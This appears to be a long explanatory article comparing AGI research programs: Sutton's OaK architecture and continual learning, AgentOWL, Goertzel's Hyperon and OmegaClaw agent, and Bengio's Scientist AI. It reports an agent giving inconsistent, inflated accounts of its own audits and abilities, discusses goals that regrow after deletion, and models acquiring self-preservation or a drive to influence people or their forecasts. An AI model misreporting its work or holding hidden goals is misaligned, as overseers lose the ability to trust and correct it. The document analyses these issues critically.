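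Suppose a robot is eight steps from its goal and can move in four directions. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of eight steps. If the robot also knows three options, such as going to the door, the window and the charger, and two of them in a row lead to the goal, it has 3² = 9 sequences of two options to compare. If the planner considers the four single steps too, there are 7² = 49 sequences of two actions.

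The saving depends on having the right options. With 100 options there are 10,000 pairs, and searching them is useless if none leads to the goal. An option also lasts as long as it needs to, whereas each level of H-JEPA predicts a fixed distance ahead.

### Three commitments

In the summary of a 2025 talk, Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), Sutton lists three features that set the design apart.

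All components learn continually, with no training period after which the agent's knowledge is fixed. The agent also plans constantly in the background while it acts.

Each weight has its own step size, which determines how far the weight moves in response to an error. The agent learns these step sizes instead of relying on an engineer to set them.

The agent builds its own abstractions in five steps. Sutton often illustrates this with a video of a baby playing with toys, and a rattle is a useful example.

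1. *Feature.* The agent constructs a feature of its situation, such as "the rattle is making a noise".
2. *Subtask.* It sets itself the problem of bringing that feature about.
3. *Option.* It learns a way of behaving that solves the problem, here grasping the rattle and shaking it until it sounds.
4. *Model.* It learns what the option leads to, including what it costs.
5. *Planning.* It uses the model to work out when shaking the rattle would be worthwhile, perhaps to get a parent's attention.

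OaK repeats this cycle and keeps checking whether the results are useful. If the planner never uses an option's model, the agent eventually deletes the model, the option and the subtask, and replaces them with a new feature.

### Choosing subtasks that respect the reward

An agent could set itself endless subtasks, most of them useless. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) tested a way to set better ones in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their main example is a simulated world of 72 cells in two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent starts in one room and earns 1 point for reaching a goal in the other. It loses 1 point for every step in a field between the start and the doorway, and each step of delay reduces the value of later rewards by 1%.

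The best route takes 18 steps, 12 around the field to the doorway and 6 more to the goal, and is worth 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84 points. Any route that enters the field has a negative total, because the penalty comes before the goal and is therefore discounted less.

Reaching the doorway is an obvious subtask. Earlier researchers often defined such subtasks as taking the shortest path, which here goes straight through the field. Sutton and colleagues kept the original rewards and added a bonus for stopping where a chosen feature is present. For feature $i$, stopping in state $s$ is worth

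$$z^i(s) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}(s) + (\bar w^i - w_i)\,x_i(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}(s)$ lists the features of the state and $\mathbf{w}$ holds the agent's current weight for each, so the first term is the agent's current estimate of the state's value. The second term replaces the current weight $w_i$ with a higher one, $\bar w^i$. In this world each cell has its own feature, the current weights start at 0, and the researchers set the doorway's higher weight to 1, so stopping there is worth 1 and stopping in an ordinary cell is worth 0. The bonus prepares the agent for times when the feature matters more than it does now. For example, a kitchen is worth little just after lunch, but an agent that has already learned an efficient way to get there can use it before dinner.

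The agent learned this option while moving at random, choosing each of the four directions a quarter of the time. A move that the option would always make therefore had a weight of four in learning, and a move that it would never make had a weight of zero. With this weighting, the agent can learn many options at once from the same random moves. Over 50,000 steps it also learned models of the option and of the four single moves, and about 20,000 steps were enough for near-optimal plans.

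Compared with planning with single moves alone, planning was much faster with the new option but slower with the shortest-path option. Sutton and colleagues suggest the shortest-path option slowed planning because every additional option requires another prediction for each state, and a route through the field was rarely part of a good plan.

Raising the higher bonus weight from 1 to 10 preserved the advantage, but at 100 the bonus outweighed the penalties and the agent went straight through the field. In a larger four-room world where moves had partly random results, the new options were also much more likely to be useful in planning than those from three other methods.

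These experiments cover four of OaK's five steps, but the researchers supplied the features, chose the doorway and ran the steps one after another. Giving every cell its own feature also made learning easier than in a neural network, because learning about one cell could not disturb what the agent knew about another.

### A step size for every weight

In a network, many weights contribute to each prediction, and an error changes all of them. Suppose that a system predicts a number from 20 inputs, each of which is randomly +1 or −1. Only one input matters, and the number also contains random noise. If $n$ weights learn with step size $\alpha$, the noise that leaks into them adds to the average squared error by

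$$\frac{\alpha n}{2 - \alpha n}$$

times the variance of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.05$, which lets a weight follow a change over about 20 examples, and all 20 weights learning, the factor is 1 and the error is double what the noise alone would cause. If only the relevant weight learns at that rate and the others stay at zero, the factor is about 0.026. The system can react just as fast to real changes, at a fraction of the cost.

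Sutton proposed a method for finding such step sizes, IDBD, in 1992. As *MetaOptimize* (2024) sets out, it keeps two extra numbers for each weight, the logarithm of the step size, $\beta$, and a fading record of the weight's recent changes, $h$:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t - \eta\, h_t\, g_t, \qquad \alpha_{t+1} = e^{\beta_{t+1}}$$

The gradient $g$ is negative when raising the weight would reduce the latest error, and $\eta$ controls how fast the step sizes change. Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and recent updates have raised a weight, so that $h = 0.5$. If raising it further would reduce the error on the next example, with $g = -2$, the step size grows by about 10.5%. If lowering it would reduce the error, with $g = 2$, the step size shrinks by about 9.5%. Noise pushes an irrelevant weight back and forth, so its step size falls. Each new example in effect tests the changes that earlier ones caused,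 which is the idea behind the "online cross-validation" in Sutton's summary of OaK.

Adam and RMSProp, two standard methods for training neural networks, also adjust the step size for each weight, but they scale it by the size of recent gradients. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) shows that this scaling ignores how the new step sizes affect the error. On simple problems, IDBD consistently improved its step sizes, while Adam and RMSProp did not.

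An OaK agent also learns values and option models by correcting each prediction with the one it makes a moment later. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) extends IDBD to this kind of learning. Some earlier extensions used one step size for all weights, so they could not learn which features mattered.

### How networks fail when learning never stops

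Neural networks are known to fail in two ways when trained continually. In *catastrophic forgetting*, new learning destroys old knowledge. In *loss of plasticity*, the network gradually loses the ability to learn. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton told an MIT audience that the field had needed reliable continual learning for 40 years and still did not have it.

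The problem is most severe when an agent learns from one example at a time. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed explains that updating a whole model on a single example damages what it has already learned. Companies avoid this by pooling data. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, updates its autocomplete model on large batches of data from many users. But a robot, or an assistant that one person wants to teach something specific, has only its own stream of experience.

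Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two remedies. One is learned step sizes, which would leave most weights almost fixed, so that a new example changes only a few. The other is continual backprop, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*. Ordinary training starts from random weights and gradually loses their variety. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and further training shows which are useful. This is also a simple way to construct features, the step that the 72-cell experiment left out.

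Sutton hopes to combine the two remedies in a large network in the next couple of years. Testing the combination at scale would be expensive. Javed doubts that anyone could simply apply the methods to an existing language model, because a network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge, so developers would have to train a new model from scratch.

### AgentOWL

Other researchers have combined options with a learned world model in harder environments than Sutton's rooms. Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, tested their system, AgentOWL, on the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye. An agent playing at random almost never reaches the distant parts of these games, because that takes a long, exact series of moves. Software converted the screen into a list of objects and their positions.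 The researchers picked a few rooms in each game, made touching each object a goal, and ordered the goals by difficulty. They counted a goal as mastered once the agent reached it in more than half of its last 100 attempts.

AgentOWL learns a separate neural network for each option, and an option can call earlier ones. A language model writes the world model as short Python programs, each predicting one effect of an option, and the system adjusts the programs' weights according to what happened in the game. The system is initially biased towards programs in which an option achieves its own goal and changes little else, so it needs less data.

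For each new goal, the agent first practises inside this world model, which is quick because one simulated step covers a whole option. What it learns there guides its exploration of the real game. The agent gradually stops relying on this guidance, so errors in the model don't have to limit its final skill. If none of its options reaches the goal reliably, a language model picks a stepping stone from the goals the agent can already achieve, and the agent starts learning to get from there to the new goal.

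For most of training, AgentOWL had mastered more goals than any baseline. The baselines without options learned faster at first but stopped improving much earlier, because they never found a series of moves that reached the harder goals. AgentOWL also led a baseline that had options but no world model, which suggests that the world model helps beyond what the options provide.

The researchers also moved the starting point in Private Eye. From there, AgentOWL's success rates on three goals it had already mastered were 2%, 1% and 26%. After it received one more option, which led from the new starting point to the old one, it reached all three goals every time without further training. The baseline, a single network for all goals, had a success rate of zero, but it did not receive the extra option. The test shows that learned skills can be recombined, but not that the agent could have found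 its own way back to the old starting point.

AgentOWL differs from OaK in the source of its knowledge. People chose its goals and their order, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail at a hard goal if it has not first learned the easier ones that lead to it. Its language model learned from human text, probably including descriptions of these famous games. The two ablated versions, one of which lacked the language model's suggestions of intermediate goals, needed more data, and in Pitfall they mastered fewer goals. Some of AgentOWL's efficiency therefore seems to come from the kind of human knowledge that Sutton wants to do without.

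### The parts that nobody has joined

| Part of OaK | Two-room experiment | AgentOWL |
|---|---|---|
| Features | One for each cell, supplied | Objects and goals, supplied |
| Subtasks | Researchers chose the doorway | Researchers listed the goals, and a language model picked stepping stones |
| Options | Learned from random wandering | Learned by neural networks from stored experience |
| Option models | Learned from 50,000 steps | Written by a language model and weighted by data |
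| Planning | After the models were complete | Practice inside the model, repeated for each goal |
| Learned step size for each weight | No, one fixed value | Not part of the method |
| Deleting options that prove useless | No | No |

Several systems have learned a model and then planned with it, including the agent of Veness and colleagues in 2011, V-JEPA 2-AC, and the agent in Sutton's own two-room world. Sutton claimed in the Sequoia interview that nobody in the field has done this, but Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions. H-JEPA partly meets that condition, because its upper levels learned by themselves to represent a robot's position and ignore its legs. But it learned from recordings and stopped learning before it planned.

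No prototype constructs its own features, turns them into options and models, plans with those, and replaces the ones that don't help, while it keeps learning. Sutton said the lack of reliable continual learning was the main reason he had no large-scale examples of OaK to show.

Components that work separately may also interfere with each other. In OaK, replacing one feature affects every subtask, option and model that depends on it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues encountered a smaller version of this problem. As a lower-level option improved, its behavior changed, so the options that called it had to keep adapting. They discarded training data from episodes that included an option whose behavior had not yet settled. This is harder to do in OaK, where skills never stop changing.

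Sutton points out that developers check and correct a language model and then freeze it. An agent that never stops learning can drift after any such check, so it has to keep its own knowledge coherent. Sutton describes this as Oak Lab's biggest ambition, but none of the experiments above tests it.

### Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. Sutton had been working at Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) describes the lab's first research post, which presents NetworkIDBD, a version of IDBD for neural networks. Standard training attributes each error to all the weights, so it learns noise along with the signal. In the lab's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern where noise overwhelmed standard training. It learns from a stream of data one step at a time, without storing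 or replaying the data. This is progress on step sizes and continual learning, but the post does not cover options or planning.

Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that the lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed concedes that this is impossible today, since holding that many weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton argues that computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts now would need only 20 in ten years. At that rate, efficiency would improve about a hundredfold in ten years, but only tenfold in five. Nobody has yet built the 2,000-watt version, although Javed thinks the right algorithms could use less power than that even now.

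### Should designers build in what they know?

Sutton wants the agent's initial design to contain nothing specific to the world. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues from the history of AI that researchers who build their own understanding into a system get quick results, but their progress levels off and general methods that can use more computing power overtake their systems. In computer vision, for example, networks that learned how to process images did better than programs with hand-written edge detectors. Sutton considers language models both an example and a counterexample, because they use enormous amounts of computing but depend on text that people wrote.

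Javed extends the argument to artificial training data. To train a drone on such data to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, an expert first has to work out what data to generate, so the drone can learn only what people already understand. If it learns from its own flights, nobody needs to understand the problem beforehand. Some skills cannot be taught by example at all. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say it.

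The main objection is that learning from experience is slow. Alfred Lin of the investment firm Sequoia pointed out in the interview that school gave him 10,000 years of accumulated knowledge much faster than experience could have. The prototypes also learned slowly. The agent in the two-room world needed about 20,000 steps to plan well among 72 cells. In Pitfall, AgentOWL took up to 5 million steps to learn to touch objects in a few rooms, even with help from a language model. At 15 steps a second, that is almost four days of continuous play. A simulated game can be sped up to shorten this time, which isn't possible with a robot.

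Javed replied that an agent could learn from human culture as part of its experience. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how long an agent starting from nothing would take to learn to read. Sutton has a better answer. People could copy an experienced agent and let each copy continue from there, so the long initial learning happens only once. The copies would still need to learn about their own surroundings, as the big world hypothesis implies.

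Sutton attributes AI's success in mathematics to its fixed rules. As in games like Go, the rules specify what each move does, so a system can plan without learning a model of the world. A household robot has no rules that specify the effects of its actions, so on this view success in mathematics doesn't show that learning from human text is enough.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Sutton does not object in principle to giving an agent prior knowledge, and Javed accepts any amount of pretraining if the model keeps learning afterwards. A model pretrained on text and video with learned step sizes could skip much of the slow start, but it would also begin with human knowledge, which Sutton expects to hold systems back in the long run.

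## Hyperon: joining symbolic reasoning to a language model

Ben Goertzel's design, OpenCog Hyperon, would start with several ready-made methods of reasoning and learning that all work on one shared memory, whereas Sutton's agent would start with no knowledge of the world and learn everything from experience. Goertzel expects general intelligence to emerge when these methods help each other. If one method can't make progress on a problem, another can continue from its partial results.

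Hyperon comes from the tradition of cognitive architectures. In Brain Inspired's *BI 158 Paul Rosenbloom* (2023), Rosenbloom defines a cognitive architecture as a model of the fixed structures and processes underlying a mind. A person's vocabulary grows over a lifetime, for example, but the way memory stores and retrieves words stays much the same. Rosenbloom, John Laird and Allen Newell developed Soar, the rule-based system described earlier, in the early 1980s. Psychologists use another cognitive architecture, ACT-R, to model how people perform tasks. It has separate modules for functions such as vision and memory, and a set of rules coordinates them. According to the University of Groningen's *PRIMs Cognitive Architecture*, which introduces a descendant of ACT-R, these architectures are used both to predict human thinking and as a basis for intelligent machines. Hyperon's designers borrow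 from cognitive science but do not try to copy the human mind in detail.

### A memory that holds its own programs

Hyperon's memory, AtomSpace, is a network of nodes and links. In an ordinary graph a link joins two nodes, but an AtomSpace link can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links. To record that Ann doubts that Bob owns the car, the system links Ann to the link between Bob and the car. AtomSpace stores facts, rules, plans and programs together.

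Alexey Potapov, one of the lead developers, explains the benefit with a chess example in the 2023 overview by Goertzel and colleagues. Suppose someone asks a language model to win a game by checkmating with a rook. The model can call a strong chess program, but it has no way to pass on the rook requirement. If both worked on one shared description of the game, they could combine their abilities to find a win that meets the requirement. The example is weaker now, because a current language model could probably write its own search program for such endings.

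Programs for AtomSpace use a language called MeTTa, which *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) describes as Hyperon's lowest-level language of thought. Its basic operation is to search for a pattern:

```
(parent Ann Bob)
(parent Bob Cal)
! (match &self (, (parent $x $y) (parent $y $z)) (grandparent $x $z))
```

The first two lines store facts. The third line searches the program's own space for two facts that share a middle person and returns `(grandparent Ann Cal)`. Words that start with a dollar sign are variables. Matching works in both directions, so a program can use a definition of addition to find numbers that add up to a known sum.

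Rules are also entries in the store, and MeTTa has functions that add and remove entries, so a running program can replace its own rules. OmegaClaw, the 2026 prototype described below, does this in a small way whenever it starts. Each of its settings begins as an empty rule, and the startup code adds a second rule that gives the setting a value. MeTTa makes rewriting easy but does not determine which rewrites are improvements. A Gödel machine would need a proof that a rewrite is an improvement, while the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a benchmark.

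This flexibility can make searches slow. Adam Vandervorst, another developer, warns that a two-step search runs the second step once for every result of the first unless a compiler improves it, so 10,000 matches in the first step would lead to 10,000 further queries. Size is also a problem. By 2023 the team had tested a version of AtomSpace with 300 million entries spread over five servers. Potapov wants AtomSpace to hold at least as much information as a large language model learns from, which LeCun estimates could be 20 trillion tokens. That is more than 60,000 times the number of entries tested, though tokens and entries are different units.

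### One inference in probabilistic logic

Hyperon's main reasoning method is Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which attaches probabilities to statements instead of treating them as true or false. Suppose that A implies B with strength 0.8, meaning that 80% of the things that are A are also B, and that B implies C with strength 0.9. Multiplying the two strengths gives 0.72, but this leaves out any things that are A and C but not B.

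To estimate how many, PLN uses base rates, which are the overall shares of things that are B and C. If these are 0.2 and 0.3, the share of C among things that are not B is

$$P(C \mid \text{not } B) = \frac{0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.2} = 0.15$$

and the strength with which A implies C is

$$P(C \mid A) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.75$$

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that once we know whether something is B, learning that it is also A does not change the probability that it is C.

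This assumption could fail at a zoo with 1,000 animals, 200 of them birds. Of the birds, 180 can fly, and so can 120 of the other animals, mostly bats. The lakeside enclosure holds 25 animals, 20 of them birds. These proportions are the same as above, so PLN's formula would give an estimate of about 19 flying animals in the enclosure. But the 20 birds could be the zoo's 20 penguins and the other five could be seals, in which case none of them could fly, even though all the formula's inputs were correct.

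PLN also records how much evidence supports each probability, so if someone counted the animals in the enclosure, the count could outweigh the estimate. Stored probabilities can also contradict each other. If C's stored base rate were 0.1, the first formula would give a probability of −0.1. A system that collects probabilities from many sources has to check for such conflicts.

### Choosing which inferences to make

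A large store allows far too many inferences to try them all. If 50 rules apply at every step, there are about 10¹⁷ chains of ten steps, and most of them lead nowhere useful. Goertzel and colleagues say the biggest challenge for PLN, and for every other logical reasoner, is *inference control*, or choosing which steps to take. They want the system to learn this by solving easy problems, finding the patterns of steps that worked, and using those patterns on slightly harder problems. In 2023 Nil Geisweiller, PLN's lead developer, had a working program that chained inferences in any direction by brute force, but it did not yet have inference control.

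Attention allocation is meant to narrow the choice. Each entry in AtomSpace has one number for its short-term importance and another for its long-term importance. The system treats these as two currencies, which entries earn by being useful for current goals and pass along their links. Entries whose short-term importance exceeds a threshold form the working memory, and reasoning can concentrate on them. The developers have to tune how quickly importance spreads, because reasoning gets stuck on a few entries if it spreads too slowly and loses focus if it spreads too quickly.

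PRIMUS is the overall scheme that coordinates these processes. It has two loops, according to a December 2025 report from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. One pursues goals, using motives generated by a component called MetaMo. The other runs in the background, looking for patterns and improving predictions. PRIMUS also includes evolutionary search, which varies and selects programs much as the Darwin Gödel Machine varies and selects agents, and learned subgoals and options like those in OaK.

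In *ActPC-Chem*, Goertzel (2024) admits that PRIMUS is large and complicated, that many aspects are only partially specified, and that there is no single best place to start building it. He proposes one possible starting point, in which small rules rewrite both data and each other, and prediction errors determine which rules survive. He illustrates it only with a thought experiment about a virtual robot bug.

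### What a reasoner could add to a language model

In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues planned to divide the work on a university physics problem among several tools. A language model would supply everyday knowledge, a parser would translate the English into logical statements, PLN would reason with them, and ordinary algebra software would do the calculations. They thought language models needed this help because the models easily went wrong on problems with several steps. In one of their examples, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer when asked to find all sequences of more than two primes spaced 10 apart. The only answer is 3, 13, 23, because one of any three numbers spaced this way is divisible by 3.

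That part of the case is much weaker now that language models can solve far harder mathematical problems than this one. Other reasons for adding symbols still hold. A person can read an explicit store of facts, trace a conclusion back to the statements behind it and correct any that are wrong. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of weights, and its written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached an answer. An explicit store also lasts beyond a single conversation, although a folder of text notes does too.

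### OmegaClaw

In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel calls OmegaClaw the first Hyperon product that an average person can chat with. It is modelled on OpenClaw, an agent program in which a language model runs continuously and uses a computer and the internet. Patrick Hammer of SingularityNET, Goertzel's AI organisation, wrote the first version in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa and connected it to AtomSpace.

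*Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from the company Fetch.ai, describes how it works. The program repeats three steps.

1. It assembles a prompt from the recent history (up to 30,000 characters by default), the results of the agent's last actions and a list of available skills.
2. The language model chooses what to do next. It can send a message, search its memory, run a command on the computer, search the web or call one of two symbolic reasoners.
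3. The program carries out the choice and adds the result to the next prompt.

The agent runs for up to 50 turns after a person sends it a message, then wakes every ten minutes for one more turn. One reasoner uses PLN and the other uses Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), another method of reasoning with uncertain knowledge. According to the guide, anyone who joins the agent's chat channel while its owner is away gains full access to the agent and to whatever it is allowed to do on the owner's machine.

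The language model therefore determines when to use logic and what inputs to give it. If it wrongly estimates the first strength in the example above as 0.6 instead of 0.8, PLN will calculate 0.60 instead of 0.75, even though its calculation is valid. The reasoner guarantees that the conclusion follows from the inputs, but the inputs may still be guesses.

In 2023, Potapov favoured almost the reverse of this arrangement, suggesting that language models could act as specialised modules controlled by explicit knowledge and reasoning. He also doubted that connecting a language model to a symbolic reasoner through prompts would be enough for human-level AGI, yet OmegaClaw connects them largely that way. Goertzel's team aims to move control step by step from the language model into AtomSpace.

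Goertzel lists several planned parts that OmegaClaw still lacks:

- *Sophisticated inference control*, so the system does not yet have the learned skill at choosing inferences that PLN needs.
- *Creative concept creation*, which would form new ideas from existing ones, for example by blending two of them.
- *Layers that link the language model's internal activity to AtomSpace*. These would learn by predictive coding, in which each part of a network adjusts itself to reduce its own prediction errors. They would let the two halves exchange more than text.

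It also leaves out most of the other tools in the Hyperon codebase. Goertzel expects filling these gaps to take a year or more.

### The agent and the honesty paper

Goertzel's main example of what OmegaClaw can do is a conversation with its first agent, Max Botnick, on SingularityNET's internal chat server. Hammer had told Max that honesty is the best policy. Goertzel thought this was too simple, and he worked with GPT-5.5-Pro and other language models to write a 30-page paper on when honesty is beneficial. The paper argues that an advanced agent gains nothing by deceiving itself, because it can play a role while keeping a separate, accurate record of what it believes.

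Max objected that the main theorem assumed an agent could detect its own dishonesty. An agent that holds conflicting beliefs in different contexts may never compare them, and a penalty for dishonesty cannot affect a fault the agent does not notice. Max proposed comparing beliefs across contexts on a fixed schedule, whether or not the agent suspects a problem.

Goertzel agreed and added a theorem. If $H$ is the agent's total dishonesty, then

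$$H \le \frac{\varepsilon + K_A + 2\lambda\zeta}{\lambda\theta - B}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for dishonesty, $\theta$ is the share of hidden faults that the checks expose, $\zeta$ is the noise in the checks, $K_A$ is their cost, $B$ is the cost of honest repairs and $\varepsilon$ is a further error term. The bound works only if $\lambda\theta$ exceeds $B$. If the checks expose nothing, $\theta$ is zero and no penalty is large enough. Even with a very large penalty, the bound is still about $2\zeta/\theta$, so noisy checks limit what the agent can achieve.

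Max then asked whether $\theta$ could grow as the checks covered more contexts. Goertzel answered with a version in which repeated rounds of checking steadily remove faults. If each round removed 20% of the remaining faults, about 11% would be left after ten rounds.

The objection is good, and Goertzel quotes the messages containing it. Much of the rest depends on what Max wrote about itself. As evidence, Max cited an earlier audit of seven of its beliefs, in which it found nothing wrong until a colleague named Kevin challenged them. Goertzel describes this audit but does not show its log.

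Max's counts of the inflated beliefs conflict. In two messages, Max wrote that five of seven beliefs were inflated and that they were caught only because of an outside challenge. In a later message, Max wrote that Kevin caught two of seven. Kevin may have caught two of the five inflated beliefs, but Max did not write that in the earlier messages. Max used the later count to estimate $\theta$ as 2/7, or about 0.286, and Goertzel presents this as the agent tying the theory to its own experience.

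The estimate also uses the wrong denominator. It divides by seven, the number of beliefs Max audited, but $\theta$ is the share of faults found. If there were five inflated beliefs, $\theta$ would be 0.4 if Kevin found two and 1 if he found all five. The penalty would have to exceed $3.5B$ with Max's figure, $2.5B$ with $\theta = 0.4$ and $B$ with $\theta = 1$.

| Claim | Evidence in Goertzel's account |
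|---|---|
| Max found a weakness in the theorem | Max's messages, quoted |
| Goertzel revised the paper in response | The new inequality |
| An outsider had exposed Max's inflated beliefs | Goertzel's retelling and Max's messages, which give different counts |
| The paper's new concepts match processes in Max's own code | Max's description of its code |
| Max wrote and validated code for auditing its beliefs | Max's description of its code |
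| The audits made Max more honest | None, since they were not running in its main loop |

The last two rows come from an exchange a few days later. Goertzel asked whether Max could change its code to apply these ideas. Max replied that it had already built the main pieces, including a detector for contradictions between contexts and a quarantine for doubtful beliefs, but was not running them in its continuous loop. It offered to activate them. The post's subtitle nevertheless states that the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly". At most, the exchange shows that Max had written code it could use.

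Max was also wrong about one of its own abilities, which is a direct reason to doubt its descriptions of itself. When Goertzel first sent a link to the paper, Max replied that it could not open Google Drive links. After Goertzel pressed the point, Max opened the link and read the paper. Max's account of its internal processes is harder to check than a claim like this.

### Does the symbolic part help?

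Goertzel thinks Max's criticism came from introspection rather than from patterns learned in training. But a language model that had read the theorem and a short note about the earlier audit might have made the same objection. To test this, someone could remove AtomSpace and the two reasoners, give the same model the same history as plain text, and repeat the conversation many times. Goertzel's post compares OmegaClaw with ordinary chatbots only by impression, reporting "noticeably more sense of a there there" in OmegaClaw.

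In a later post, *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel sets a stricter standard. He proposes starting from a group of OmegaClaw agents, adding one mechanism at a time, and comparing each new version with its parent under matched conditions. He wants ablations to confirm that the new mechanism caused any gain, and he wants the gain to persist when the tasks change. He lists "One impressive demonstration or one narrow benchmark win" among the things that would not be enough, so by his standard the honesty conversation does not count as evidence of progress towards AGI. He acknowledges that his team did not yet have the tests the method needs. They plan ten test environments, including a maze, a virtual science laboratory and a simulated society.

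AgentOWL uses a language model to write its world model as short programs. In a 2026 comparison, it did better than a baseline without a world model, which is some evidence that a readable, symbolic model can help an agent. But the baseline also had no language model, and a neural network chose the moves in both systems, so the comparison cannot isolate what symbols add to a language model.

Goertzel also warns that comparisons of this kind can be hard to interpret, because general intelligence may emerge only when many mechanisms work together, so that 20 of them succeed where any 19 would not. A disappointing result from a partial prototype would then prove little. He argues that a good mechanism should still improve some measurements by itself, even if it makes others slightly worse, and he recommends testing mechanisms separately and in every combination. Three mechanisms require eight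 versions, but 20 require over a million, so in practice he would have to choose which combinations to test. If he is wrong about separate gains, testing step by step could lead researchers to discard parts that a complete Hyperon needs.

One of Goertzel's claims would be easier to test. In *Goals That Grow Back*, he suggests that OmegaClaw systems can truly have goals, because a goal spreads through an agent's long-term memory and would regrow if someone deleted the explicit record. An experimenter could delete the record in many copies of an agent, then check whether the behaviour returns and whether it still returns without the symbolic memory. Regrowth of a harmful goal would be a serious problem, because a person who deleted the goal from a readable store might wrongly conclude that the agent no longer had it.

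## Scientist AI: building a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wants to build Scientist AI, a highly intelligent system that has no goals and only estimates how likely statements are to be true. LeCun's agent, by contrast, would have fixed drives, and Goertzel thinks Hyperon agents can truly have goals. Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. LawZero plans to use it first as a guardrail that vets the actions of other AI systems.

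### Intelligence with little agency

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe three ingredients of agency, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* means preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess engine prefers winning. *Intelligence* is skill at learning and reasoning. LawZero wants a system with as much intelligence as possible, but few affordances and little goal-directedness.

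A system can also acquire goals that nobody intended. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace this to the two main stages of training a language model. A model that learns to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward answers that people approve of, which can teach the model to influence people. Their design changes both the training data and what training rewards. It has four parts:

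- The *Predictor* takes a statement and its context and returns a probability. It keeps no memory from one question to the next.
- The *Explainer* suggests further statements that bear on the question, much as a proof sketch helps someone judge whether a theorem is true.
- The *Scaffold* is ordinary code that calls the Predictor and determines what to release.
- The *Guardrail* is the Predictor in a second role, estimating the harm that an answer or action would cause.

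The Predictor can answer immediately, or it can judge several sets of statements from the Explainer and average the results. Fornasiere and colleagues think the Explainer doesn't need to be trustworthy as long as the Predictor, which checks its suggestions, is neutral.

### Separating what is true from what people say

LawZero plans to rewrite the training data in a step it calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proved theorems would remain plain facts. Every other statement would become a record of who made it and when. For example, the false claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards would become the true record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated this in 2025.

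The truth of the claim then becomes a *latent variable*, something nobody has observed directly and whose probability the Predictor has to infer. Suppose a drug has a 20% chance of working before any evidence comes in. Its manufacturer would announce success 90% of the time if it worked and 70% of the time if it didn't. After the announcement, the probability that it works is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 0.24$$

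If the announcement came instead from an independent laboratory that wrongly reports success only 5% of the time, the probability that the drug works would be 0.82. A thousand websites copying the manufacturer would add almost no evidence, because they would copy it whether or not the drug worked. But training a language model to predict the text of those websites would make it more likely to repeat the claim.

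The Predictor needs to learn what "the drug works" means even when the data are mostly reports. So when a record contains a claim, the design requires the Explainer to consider the claim's truth as a possible explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect real facts to be favored as explanations because they explain so much at once. If a drug works, that explains trial reports, doctors' notes and patients' comments in several languages.

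They support this with informal arguments and suggest ways to test it, such as checking whether answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated. The assumption is weakest where most people share the same mistake, because their beliefs then explain their reports as well as the truth would. Only direct measurements can then distinguish belief from truth.

### Keeping consequences out of training

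A forecaster who cares only about accuracy may still have a reason to interfere with the events being predicted. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then makes the prediction come true by playing badly for Brazil. The proposed remedy is *consequence invariance*, which means that nothing in training may depend on the effects of the system's answers on the world. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between saved versions by how accurate their forecasts proved after release. They can, however, add later observations to the dataset for a new training run.

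The Predictor still has to understand that forecasts can change events. Suppose depositors stay calm if the published probability that a bank will fail is below 50%, and rush to withdraw their money otherwise. The bank then fails with probability 5% in the first case and 90% in the second, so both 5% and 90% are accurate forecasts. The design looks for such values by asking what the probability would be if the system published $q$:

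$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

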